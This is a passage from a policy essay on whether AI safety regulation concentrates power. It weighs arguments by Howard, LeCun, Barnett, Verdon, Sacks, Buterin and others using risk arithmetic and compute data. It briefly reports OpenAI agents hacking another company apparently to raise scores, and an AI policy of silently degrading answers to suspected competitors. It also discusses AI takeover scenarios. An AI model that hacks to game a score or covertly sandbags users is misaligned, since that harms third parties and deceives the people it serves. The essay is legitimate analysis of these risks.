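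The optimist in the worked example is 98% sure of alignment. If new rules halve the chance that misaligned AI would take over, from 50% to 25%, her takeover risk falls from 1% to 0.5%. But if the same rules raise k, the chance that obedient AI leads to lasting rule by a few, from 10% to 11%, her concentration risk rises by almost one percentage point, so her total risk goes up. For the pessimist who gives alignment a 20% chance, the rules cut the takeover risk from 40% to 20%. Even if they raised k to 100%, they would add only 18 points of concentration risk, so his total risk would still fall slightly.

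So two people can agree about exactly how licensing would affect the distribution of power and still reasonably disagree about licensing. But this gives the optimist no reason to oppose regulation in general. By her figures, a rule that lowered k by one point would be worth having even if it did nothing to reduce misalignment.

### How a safety rule could widen the gap

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the machine learning researcher Jeremy Howard explains in detail how step 3 might happen. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps licences to develop them. Several of the white paper's authors had links to OpenAI or Google.

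Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its users will never do harm with it. A developer who has to give that guarantee can't release the model itself, only a restricted service such as a chat window. The developer's own staff can still retrain the full model for new tasks, study and alter its internal workings, and use it to build its successor faster than any outsider could.

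If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, everyone who wants money or power will try to gain access to it or control over it. Some will steal a model or pay to train one. Others will seek senior jobs at the companies that own the models or the government departments that regulate them, and Howard expects well-meaning organisations to end up run by people who are expert at pursuing profit. The board that grants the licences could itself become the most powerful group in the world.

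His warning is about the case in which AI becomes enormously powerful, which is also the case the rules are meant for. If AI progress levels off instead, he thinks licensing would do some harm by letting big companies influence their regulator, but society could tolerate that harm.

Howard is less consistent about how well the rules would work. He calls the attempt to control AI "pointless and ineffective", because thieves can easily copy a model and volunteers could train one together on their gaming computers. He also put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which he reckoned any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. The group with full access would then include those companies, most governments and many criminals, so it would no longer be small. Howard answers that everyone else would still be at their mercy. That would be a grim society, but several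 thousand rivals might restrain one another in a way a single clique wouldn't.

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun made a version of this argument that requires much less powerful AI in a speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). LeCun expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, eventually through assistants in their glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He says that because every AI system is biased, democracy and cultural diversity will be in danger if a handful of American and Chinese companies own the assistants. He therefore argues that countries that can't afford to build their own models need open ones to adapt. He compares restricting access to AI on security grounds to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century.

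LeCun says language models are good at storing knowledge and repeating it on request but are smart only at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check their answers. He doesn't expect human-level AI within two or three years. These views are consistent with his fear of concentrated power, since an assistant doesn't have to be brilliant to influence what a billion people read. But the power he describes is mainly influence over opinion, and a company could have a lot of that influence without having lasting control of a country.

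The dangers he calls overstated in the speech also differ from the one in step 1, which is AI taking over. He means criminals using AI to hack computers or design biological weapons. His own exception counts against his view on hacking, because breaking into computers is largely a coding problem. OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026 without anyone asking them to.

### Enforcing a pause everywhere

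A licence lets some companies build advanced AI, while a pause is supposed to stop all of them. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that a long enough pause would plausibly require a global police state. His essay was part of the same online debate as Quintin Pope's essay on centralisation.

Barnett begins by explaining how a short pause could become a long one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear programme for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. An AI pause might be even harder to lift if companies first had to prove their systems safe, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. Barnett estimates a 10% to 50% chance of restrictions that have no fixed end and delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

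He then argues that keeping such a pause going would require a very strong international authority, probably a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though most of them would gain from doing so, because any country that refuses to cooperate attracts other countries' money. A country that broke an AI pause could gain far more, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

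That authority's job would get harder every year as training got cheaper. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision halves about every nine months. If the same rate held for AI in general, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $100,000 in ten years, even if chips never improved. To enforce the pause, inspectors would then have to watch ordinary computers, not just a few large data centres, and stop researchers from publishing ideas that made training more efficient.

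This is a good argument against a decades-long pause, but it barely applies to one that lasts a year, and Barnett says he is quite uncertain about short pauses. He is also sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and to licences for deploying powerful AI. Howard thinks licensing strongly promotes centralisation, so the two could agree about the dangers of a world government and still disagree about a licensing bill.

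One commenter replied that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely, since people and governments would give up the pause before they accepted it. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already live in closed autocracies. He granted there was a decent argument for preventing AI because it enables totalitarianism, but he thought building a totalitarian state to prevent it would be self-defeating. His concession means that either pausing AI or building it could lead to tyranny, and he doesn't estimate how likely building it is to do so.

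In the same debate, Nora Belrose said she thought a worldwide pause was unlikely ever to happen, and that if it did, the government needed to enforce it would make permanent tyranny unacceptably likely. Only the second objection is about concentrated power. If she's right that governments won't agree to a worldwide pause, the realistic danger is a pause in some countries and not others.

She objected to that as well. She argued that researchers would move their work to countries with looser rules, while chips kept improving everywhere. By her figures, chips would be at least sixteen times as fast after ten years, so lifting the pause could cause a sudden jump in ability and leave one or a few AI systems far ahead of everything else. In this scenario AI systems would hold the power. Her optimism about alignment doesn't fully remove this worry, because she thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic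 misalignment comes from sudden jumps.

It also matters whether the enforcers obey their own ban. A government that denied advanced AI to everyone, including itself, could be brutal, but it would still need human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A government that banned AI for everyone else and kept the best systems for itself would be more frightening.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In a 2026 interview with the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu, he imagined what would happen if people who fear AI got their way. They would create a world government, merge the leading laboratories into it, and persuade the public that ordinary people couldn't be trusted with AI. The government's AI would then understand the population well enough to manufacture consent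 for anything, and democracy would be an illusion, an outcome Verdon said he would rather die than allow.

Hsu reasoned that if the rules left out Singapore, Singapore would build the best AI and win. He concluded that the rules have to cover everyone, and that whoever runs them can control the rest of humanity. Verdon added that power attracts people who want it. He told Hsu that he thinks Dario Amodei is a good person, but that somebody less honest could take over Anthropic.

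This last point is strong, and similar to Boaz Barak's objection to trusting the good guys. The rest of Verdon's argument is weaker. He says that centralised control "doesn't scale", that some rebellious group will always escape it, and that China and America would secretly break any agreement to pause. Each of these claims makes the total control in his scenario less likely. He could reply, like Belrose, that a failed attempt at control would still do harm. But then he needs to say how much, because a pause that everyone evades would not create the total control of *1984*.

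### A mere tool and an instrument of total control

Many people who make the regulation argument describe AI as a harmless tool when discussing misalignment and as an instrument of total control when discussing government. Howard calls models "nothing but mathematical functions" that can only calculate numbers, yet says the groups that hold them could become more powerful than any state. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Verdon counts among e/acc's supporters, takes a similar view of the technology. In the podcast conversation *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, Andreessen and Ellis (2025) discuss why AI is best understood as code and how debates about nuclear technology resemble today's fears about AI.

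David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, has said that the future to fear is *1984* rather than *The Terminator*. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sacks warned of a "central government AI" in June 2026. Sacks said such a system would go far beyond moderating what people post, and could rewrite history, put Americans under mass surveillance, and make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

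These claims are consistent, because a tool can serve a tyrant, and the more reliably it obeys, the better it serves him. A surveillance system with no aims of its own has no sympathy for the people it watches. Saying that AI is a tool is close to asserting operator alignment. Anyone who believes that AI is a tool and that it will be very powerful has accepted the first two premises of the argument that easy alignment should make people worry about concentrated power.

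It would be contradictory to dismiss AI takeover because AI will always be too weak, and then fear a government whose AI could outwit the whole population. It would also be contradictory to claim that AI has no drives when a company owns it but acquires some when a state does. Verdon comes close to the second contradiction. He told Hsu that today's models are "stateless machines" with little or no interest in their own survival, which start up, read their notes, do some work and shut down. But he has also called the single dominant AI he fears "nefarious". He may only mean that its owners would be nefarious. If he means the AI itself, his claim depends on the theory of power-seeking AI that he rejected.

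He doesn't fully reject it. He accepts that developers could build AI that wants to survive, and thinks that people who threaten to bomb its data centres would then be provoking a war. He also argues that people who obsess over a bad future help bring it about, for instance by training models on hacking to study it. He may be partly right, but the same argument would apply to people who obsess over a future like the one in *1984*.

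A lack of drives is also less reassuring than it sounds, since OpenAI's agents attacked another company apparently just to get higher scores. The attack weakens Howard's argument too. He says developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it, so governments should regulate only uses. But the only people using these agents were testing them, so a law that covered only finished products would have given no one a duty to prevent the attack.

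Verdon also differs from the others in his values, which affects step 4. He told Hsu that he wants to extend the life of civilisation as a whole and be impartial about what it is made of, and that he is at peace with a future that includes machines wholly independent of people. Someone who cares about humans in particular could agree with all his probabilities and still think an AI takeover would be far worse than he does. His case against safety rules therefore rests partly on a moral view that most voters probably don't hold.

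### Concentration without any safety rules

These writers all take concentrated power seriously, so they avoid the mistake of accepting that alignment is easy and forgetting who will be in charge. The remaining question is whether they are as concerned about power that safety rules did not help create.

Howard points out that companies already use AI to improve AI, which helps the leaders pull further ahead. Google has more data than anyone else, makes its own chips and learns from its users' behaviour, so its success brings more success. He thinks regulation would strengthen this tendency, but he never says the tendency would disappear without it. Neither does LeCun, and the handful of proprietary companies he describes already exists. LeCun does call the victory of open platforms inevitable because they are cheaper and more secure, and he recalls how free software wiped out the expensive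 proprietary systems that ran websites in the 1990s. But no regulator stopped Meta's leaders from playing an important part in his plans for a shared global model, and he says his attempt to get them to do so "didn't quite fly".

Verdon thinks the greatest danger is a huge gap in capabilities, whether the leader is a company or a country. Reason's December 2024 interview, *Guillaume Verdon*, presents his chip company, Extropic, as part of an effort to keep AGI beyond the control of any single corporation or government. He accuses Anthropic of being obsessed with building one dominant AI, and he wants even Elon Musk, whom he admires, to have competitors. He proposes open-source AI and something like a Second Amendment for computing power, which would give everyone the right to own the hardware. He accepts that some regulation might make sense eventually, but thinks none is best for now.

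If the gap can open without regulation, having no regulation isn't enough to close it. Suppose k is 10% with no safety rules and 12% with badly designed ones. Verdon would be right to oppose the bad rules, but scrapping them would still leave five-sixths of the danger. He relies on open models and competition to deal with the rest, but people who have a right to own a computer may still be unable to afford a data centre.

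Sacks's June warning was a response to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders rather than to safety regulation. The bill would give the federal government half of each big AI company, both to share the profits and to let the government block decisions that could harm Americans. Sacks said he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax" on chief executives who had frightened the public, but that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government that was already under way.

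Sacks's concern clearly extends to elected governments, including one run by his own side. Ma reports that later the same day President Trump, Sacks's former boss, spoke favourably of a partnership that might give the American people a stake in AI companies, and that Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. A plan to share profits could now lead to state control, even if nobody feared rogue AI. Sacks is more confident that market competition will keep private companies in check. If he is wrong, a company could do much of what he fears from the state.

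Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the opposite view of AI's dangers but reaches a similar worry. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he says that AI could enable cyberattacks, biological weapons and other catastrophes. He therefore rejects step 1, but he still objects to using safety to justify leaving the best AI to a handful of companies. He blames incentives more than any law. Training a new frontier model now costs billions, he says. Most of the 2,000 companies on Howard's list would hesitate to spend that much. Konwinski adds that the universities behind many of the original breakthroughs can barely get access to the resulting systems.

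Konwinski's best example is a policy Anthropic had in 2026, under which its AI could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers complained and the company reversed it. Konwinski thinks the real problem was that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. Verdon complained to Hsu about a similar practice, calling it a quiet poisoning of people's source of truth. Both are right to be alarmed, and the example shows that a company can restrict access to AI without any government telling it to. Repealing safety laws wouldn't have prevented this, but a law requiring companies to disclose such restrictions might have.

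### Rules that bind the largest companies

Step 3 is much more convincing for some rules than for others. A compulsory safety test that costs $10 million would add half a percent to the cost of a $2 billion training run but double the cost of a $10 million one, so big companies might welcome it as a way to get rid of small ones. Exempting everyone who spends less than $100 million would avoid that problem.

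The exemption only partly answers Howard's objection. He worries about newcomers who want to match the best existing models, and this law would impose its full burden on them just as they were becoming serious rivals. Legislators could make the duties grow with a company's size, or apply the strictest ones only to whoever is in front. Suppose the leading company is nine months ahead. If it alone has to wait three months before using a new model to build the next one, its lead shrinks to about six months, but if every company has to wait, its lead stays the same. This is Pope's distinction between pauses that bind everyone and pauses that bind only some. It supports regulation whenever the rules bind the leaders, but counts against it when the leaders are abroad or belong to the government, and so are beyond the law's reach.

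A rule creates the gap Howard describes when it keeps a model from the public but lets its developer go on using it. Barring the developer from using it too, until the tests are done, would avoid this. His argument therefore counts most against safety laws that cover only public release, and it gives people who fear concentrated power a reason to want rules about what companies do with unreleased models.

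Howard would rather have governments punish harmful uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure the equipment a malicious user would need, such as machines that print DNA. He admits that securing the machines would be a big job, but says it would be much smaller and less intrusive than restricting all the world's computers. These measures leave access to models open and would help against criminals. They would do less to restrain a president who uses AI inside his own security services, because he can decide not to enforce the rules against himself.

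Open-weight models are the hardest case for supporters of regulation. As Howard notes, an open model could be identical to an approved commercial one and still fail to meet the same safety guarantee, because anyone can retrain it. An exemption for small developers doesn't help once an open model is as capable as the best closed ones. Legislators then have to choose between allowing a release that could be misused and can't be taken back, and imposing a restriction that does favour large companies. Howard would accept the risk. He compares open access to the Enlightenment's decision to trust ordinary people with education and the vote, and expects most people to use AI to create and protect. But one person with a biological weapon could kill thousands, which is far more harm than one voter can do, so the comparison holds only if defenders can keep up with attackers.

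### Delay without a monopoly

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to separate delaying a dangerous technology from letting one party monopolise it, two things that the regulation argument tends to treat as the same. In late 2023 he noticed that libertarians were starting to worry about technologies that might centralise power. In polls on three online platforms, he asked whether people would rather let one party monopolise a technology too dangerous for everyone to have or delay it by ten years. He named three different monopolists in different versions of the question, and an overwhelming majority chose the delay every time.

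The people who answer Buterin's polls aren't representative of the public, and the question didn't let them choose to release the technology and take the risk, which most of them might have preferred. It also didn't specify who would enforce the delay, so the answers can't settle Barnett's worry about a world government. But they do show that people can fear concentrated power and still want to slow a technology down, rather than treating the danger of a monopoly as a reason for speed.

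Buterin was surprised by how one-sided the results were and wondered whether people had overcorrected. He argued that technology has brought enormous benefits, including much longer lives, so even a ten-year delay would be very harmful.

Buterin and Verdon debated the matter in March 2026, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). Buterin's alternative to e/acc is d/acc (defensive or decentralised acceleration). He wants to speed up the technologies that protect people and spread power, and to be more careful with the rest. He thinks an island that trades by sea is more likely to value freedom and openness because it is easier to defend, while people on an open steppe must conquer or be conquered. Better defences, in his view, would make the whole world a little more like the island.

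According to the news site Coinlive, he said that AGI in eight years would be safer than AGI in four. He thought a four-year delay would be worth it but a four-hundred-year delay would not, and he questioned whether humanity could really choose the slower path. This claim is more limited than the ones either side usually attacks. A government might manage a four-year delay by regulating a few large data centres, before training became so cheap that enforcing the delay would require Barnett's police state.

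Verdon and Buterin both want open-source AI and widely spread power, but they disagree about whether faster development helps. Verdon thinks that many developers moving quickly will keep any one of them from dominating. Buterin thinks some kinds of progress favour whoever is already strong, so it matters which kinds come first. Buterin's position is easier to defend in one respect, because he treats both loss of control and concentrated power as reasons for caution and doesn't have to assume that either risk is negligible.

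His technical proposals are less convincing. They include cryptographic proofs that would let outsiders audit an AI's decisions without seeing the model itself, and online voting systems to share control over how companies deploy it. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, a cryptocurrency news article about the debate, points out that such tools don't address who controls the hardware. A few companies make the chips, and a few others own most of the large data centres. In many of these voting systems, people vote with tokens they can buy, so the AI companies could buy control of the body meant to restrain them. An audit might still expose a hidden loyalty or a biased answer, which would be valuable, but someone would need the power to act on it.

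### Building a public alternative

Konwinski proposes a different counterweight, a large research commons outside the leading companies. It would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale computing power, access to the best models and support staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it. His precedent is the internet, which could have become a closed system owned by telephone and computer companies, but a few people chose open protocols at critical moments and whole industries grew up on them. A commons could still study dangerous models without publishing them, since he explicitly isn't asking for openness at all costs.

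Konwinski's commons avoids the choice between regulating AI and letting the richest companies get further ahead. Outside researchers with real access could check the companies' claims, find faults that staff had missed or chosen not to report, and look for hidden loyalties as well as misalignment. Konwinski concedes that the commons wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but he hopes that having less money will lead its researchers to ideas the companies have overlooked. That may well happen in science, but it wouldn't give the public its own means of countering a company or president with much stronger AI.

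LeCun's Project Tapestry spreads the work across countries instead. Each participant trains a shared model on its own computers and exchanges only the resulting parameters, the numbers that store what the model has learned, so none has to give up its data. Anyone can adapt the finished model. Groups from Europe, India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere attended a first workshop in Paris in May 2026. LeCun thinks the model could eventually outperform proprietary systems. It will probably have to if it is to attract users, since he also says that people will just use whichever system is best.

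If a commons had its own frontier-scale computers, someone would have to decide who could use them and for what. Konwinski objects to scientists needing permission from a few individuals at private companies, but a committee appointed by the commons' main funder could put them in much the same position. Splitting the money and machines among several universities and countries would make that less likely, but each would have smaller machines.

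## Whether competition and institutions would keep power spread out

Konwinski's commons and LeCun's shared model are plans to spread AI more widely than the market does. Some optimists think such plans are unnecessary because many companies and countries will have obedient AI and keep one another in check. This is the most direct reason for someone who believes alignment is easy not to worry much about concentrated power. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, these optimists think k, the chance that capable and obedient AI leaves a few people in lasting control, is small.

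### Barnett's trust in institutions

Matthew Barnett, who warned in 2023 that enforcing a long AI pause might require a police state, wrote in April 2024 that alignment would probably be "somewhat easy" (*Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Effective Altruism Forum). He had spent dozens of hours testing GPT-4 and found it more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans, even in thought experiments too strange to have appeared in its training data. He also expected alignment to keep working as AI improved, because judging an action is usually easier than thinking of it. People could therefore assess an AI slightly smarter than themselves, correct it during training, and then use it to help align the next one.

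Ryan Greenblatt replied that by this logic GPT-2 could oversee GPT-4 through a chain of models of intermediate size. As he recalled the research, such chains had helped with chess puzzles but not with training the models that score ChatGPT's answers.

Barnett also doubted that any single AI would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He compared AIs to genetically engineered people, who might become cleverer than everyone else but would mostly work within existing institutions. He expected misaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property. He also expected a strong social response to AI even if safety advocates did nothing, because he found it hard to name any technology that society regulates too little. Greenblatt suggested synthetic biology and AI itself as examples.

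These are coherent reasons to think that AI won't take over, but they apply less well to people who use AI to do so. Barnett is thinking of institutions withstanding an attack from outside. A president who wants to cancel an election already controls some of those institutions, so he doesn't need to overthrow the government by surprise. The strong response that Barnett expects would also come largely from governments, so it would be a poor safeguard against a head of government.

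Trusting institutions to stop AI from taking over makes concentrated power a larger risk by comparison, unless one trusts them about as much to stop people from doing so. For someone who gives alignment an 80% chance, k had to exceed 12.5% in the earlier table for concentrated power to be the larger risk. If sturdy institutions cut the chance of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%, k only has to exceed 1.25%. These numbers are illustrative and aren't Barnett's.

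Barnett returned to the subject in November 2025 with the two co-founders of his start-up Mechanize, which aims to automate work. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that engineers make a technology safe by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them. They expect this to work for AI because there is a wide range between a powerless agent and one that could conquer the world. They put Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it off but it couldn't easily take over the world either. They say AI systems will pass through the same middle range, which will give people time to correct them.

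The essay replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book about misaligned AI and doesn't discuss people who seize power with AI that obeys them. This omission doesn't make the essay inconsistent. Its argument could be extended to cover them, since society could also watch a company or president become too powerful and step in. But correcting people is harder. GPT-4 couldn't lobby against the changes OpenAI made for GPT-5, whereas Microsoft can lobby, sue and hire the regulator's best staff, and a president can dismiss whoever is trying to correct him.

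A person can want faster AI progress and still fear concentrated power. Jaime Sevilla runs Epoch AI, the research group where Mechanize's founders used to work. According to the LessWrong post *You Better Mechanize*, he cares about safety but worries mainly about concentrated power, and has substantial motivation to speed AI up.

### When the powerful need the rules too

A related reason to trust institutions is that powerful people benefit from them. *The case for AI property rights* makes this argument about AI systems. It proposes letting them own property, and argues that they would then have little reason to rob humans, even if they easily could. If they did, each AI would fear being robbed next, and there would be less to buy because others would stop working and investing.

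The same reasoning applies to people with obedient AI. If a president confiscated one billionaire's data centres, every other billionaire would worry, and some would have the means to resist. This fear protects ordinary people less well. Once machines do the work, taking a pensioner's savings doesn't interrupt production, and the ruling group can agree among themselves that such people don't count. Governments have often robbed an unpopular minority while protecting everyone else's property. People can also keep their property without having a share of power. In Rose Hadshar's slower scenario, people grow richer while a handful of oligarchs make the decisions without needing to confiscate anything.

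More generally, Hadshar told Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and it isn't clear that they will carry over to AI. Someone with a huge, fast AI workforce might bypass them. A court that takes six months to hear a case can still punish a minister who broke the law, but by then the minister's AI staff may have reorganised the police. Courts could also use AI to work faster, if someone provides it and judges are willing to rely on it.

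### Sacks's case from competition

David Sacks based his argument more on competition than on institutions. In August 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". According to *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025), he said that five big American companies, which he didn't name, kept overtaking one another with models that performed about equally well on tests. Pessimists, he said, had expected a single model to improve itself rapidly and leave its competitors behind. He added that open models offered "80%–90% of the capability at 10%–20% of the cost", and that start-ups would build specialised products on top of the general models. He concluded that power was too widely spread for the "Orwellian" outcome in which one model or faction rules everybody else.

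He was right that the race was close, but this was weaker evidence than he thought, because many people who fear a runaway lead expect it to begin only when AI can do most AI research. They would also have expected a close race in August 2025.

"Orwellian" is also an unlucky choice of word, because the world of *1984* is multipolar, meaning that several actors have similar strength. Its three superstates are too evenly matched to conquer one another, and their endless war helps each regime control its own population. A balance of power between countries can protect them from one another without protecting the people who live in them.

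Smaller countries may get even less protection. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (June 2026), Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that most countries outside the United States and China will by default bear all of AI's risks and get almost none of its benefits. He suggests that they look for bargaining power in things that will stay scarce when intelligence is abundant, but admits that America would still have more leverage.

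Sacks has continued to defend open models. In July 2026, by then a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, he criticised efforts to label Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft. He said this would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) gives two of his examples, the American companies Thinking Machines and Cursor, which both further trained Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on their own data.

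Those examples do show that a model published in one country can strengthen competition in another. They also show how much American competition depends on a few Chinese companies, which could stop publishing their best models whenever they or their government decided to.

### Three different claims about competition

"Competition will keep power spread out" runs together three claims:

- Many companies build advanced AI.
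- Their best models are about equally capable.
- Ordinary people, and the bodies that are supposed to hold the powerful to account, can use AI well enough to protect themselves.

Sacks had good evidence for the claims about companies and their models. His evidence for the claim about ordinary people was mostly that open models are cheap and easy to adapt. That matters to a business choosing software, but it doesn't show that a citizen could stand up to a government.

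Suppose a country has a competitive AI market, in which five companies have equally good models and equal market shares. The government buys from all of them. One company's AI runs the army's logistics, another analyses surveillance footage for the police, and the other three supply the tax office, the electoral office and the lawyers who draft decrees. Then the president loses an election and orders all five systems to help him stay in office. If the systems have operator alignment, they all obey, because the government is the customer and the president speaks for the government.

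The president didn't need a monopoly supplier. Competition may even have helped him, because if one company had insisted on limits, as Anthropic did with the American defence secretary in early 2026, he could have gone to the other four. The opposition, the newspapers and the courts may have had the same five models. Those would have helped them work out what he was doing and organise against him, but wouldn't have given them access to the police files or control of the army.

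*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses the term "asymmetric advantage" for cases where someone combines AI with other resources that most people lack. A government, for example, could combine AI with its security services. A company could make its AI available to everyone and still keep almost all of the economic benefit because of its market position.

Competition protects better against the heads of AI companies than against heads of government. Tom Davidson thought a company would struggle to keep secret control of hundreds of different AI systems in an army, and more suppliers would make that harder still. Suppose that k is 10%, with four percentage points from company leaders and six from heads of government. If competition removes three-quarters of the danger from companies and none from governments, k falls to 7%. That reduction is worthwhile, but an optimist who is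 98% sure of alignment can keep ranking AI takeover first only if k is about 1% or less.

### How close the competitors are

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model capability. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of eight points, or four months. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the lag had widened slightly, from around three months in October 2025.

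Open models are further behind the frontier at hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) is more optimistic, as one would expect from an organisation that campaigns for open software. On the ranking it used in September, the four best models were closed and the next four were open. The best open model scored three points below the leader, at 60% of the price. Mozilla also measured how long a task models can complete, and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind. With that lag, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, so if the best closed model could manage 12 hours of work, the best open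 one could manage about seven.

Mozilla found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That projection is unreliable because the gap fluctuates with each release. On Epoch's index, the gap was five points at the start of September, compared with an average of eight earlier in the year.

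All these figures compare publicly available models and leave out those that companies use only internally. Claude Mythos Preview suggests that this omission matters. In April 2026, because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In a June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI judged its ability to exploit software flaws to be about seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

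The public waited about two months for a restricted version. If open models were a further four months behind, as usual, anyone relying on them was about six months behind the organisations Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic's own staff had the model even earlier. Limiting early access was a sensible way to help defenders, but Anthropic decided which organisations qualified.

### Who has the computers

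Computing power gives the strongest evidence that no single company dominates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI separately puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI computing power at 10% to 15%. The other shares in the table are rough estimates derived from that figure.

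| Developer | Estimated use (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range (million) | Rough share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 10–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 9–14% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6–9% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4–5% |

Epoch thinks the five together probably used less than half of the total. A chief executive who controlled a tenth of the world's AI computing power would have a formidable AI workforce, but everyone else combined would have nine times as much computing power.

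Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, including their competitor Google. SpaceX also rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Some of these companies could therefore cut off a rival's computing power, at least once their contracts allowed it. The hardware comes from even fewer companies. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

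Thousands of AI users rent from five American companies, which makes control easier for a government that wants it. The American president doesn't have to subdue the users if he can put pressure on those companies.

Access to computing power also limits what an open model can do for the public. Suppose a newspaper runs a model as good as OpenAI's on 100 rented chips. OpenAI has about 17,000 times as much computing power, so it can run that many times more copies. The two models would score the same on any test of capability, but OpenAI's copies could do as much work as the staff of a large government, while the newspaper's could do only as much as a few very good researchers.

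The market could also lose competitors for purely financial reasons. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that if the AI boom collapses, as the railway boom did, dominant companies could absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first. Someone who bases a low k on the number of AI companies is therefore also assuming that enough of them will stay financially healthy.

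### Whether a small lead would stay small

How much a four-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Epoch's figures imply that the leaders gain about two points a month, so open models that are four months behind trail by about eight points. If AI started doing most of the research and the pace tripled to six points a month, the same four-month lag would leave them 24 points behind, roughly the distance between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.

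The gap would be larger if only the leader had the AI researchers. If the leader improved at the new pace for a year while everyone else improved at the old one, the gap would be 56 points. This is an extreme case because it assumes the followers learn nothing from the leader.

In practice, AI companies learn a great deal from one another. Researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and competitors can train their own models on a leading model's answers. Even a product that reveals no secrets shows that something is possible, so others waste less effort on ideas that don't work. Prices also fall. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer matched the world's best models within a year.

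The leader may also run short of chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years. This was possible because the leading developers were using only part of the world's supply. Once they use most of it, their computing power can't grow much faster than chip production, and Epoch AI suggests that this could slow them down. This is only partly reassuring, because by then those few companies would be using most of the world's AI computing power.

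One weakness in the argument from leaks is that ideas may stop leaking just when a leak would do most to spread power. In his 2024 exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt estimated about a 3% chance that AI able to speed up AI research tenfold would arrive that year. He thought the theft of such an AI by foreign actors would be so bad for America that even this small chance justified regulation to keep it secure. Governments that agree with him will guard the most powerful models best.

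A lead also has to last long enough to be useful. An AI company that is four months ahead probably couldn't build a robot army before its competitors caught up, and getting secretly loyal AI into an army would take time too. A short lead therefore constrains company leaders. But a head of state who already has an automated army may need only a few days, and he has to be ahead of his own parliament, not other countries.

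### Dangerous abilities and central control

Some people think that spreading advanced AI widely would be a disaster even if it prevented a dictatorship. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that superintelligent AI could design cheap weapons that threaten everybody, and that defenders wouldn't be able to stop them all. Every country, company or individual with such an AI would be a danger to civilisation. On this view, the only solution is to prevent most of them from ever building one. The post therefore rejects the defensive and decentralised parts of Vitalik Buterin's d/acc.

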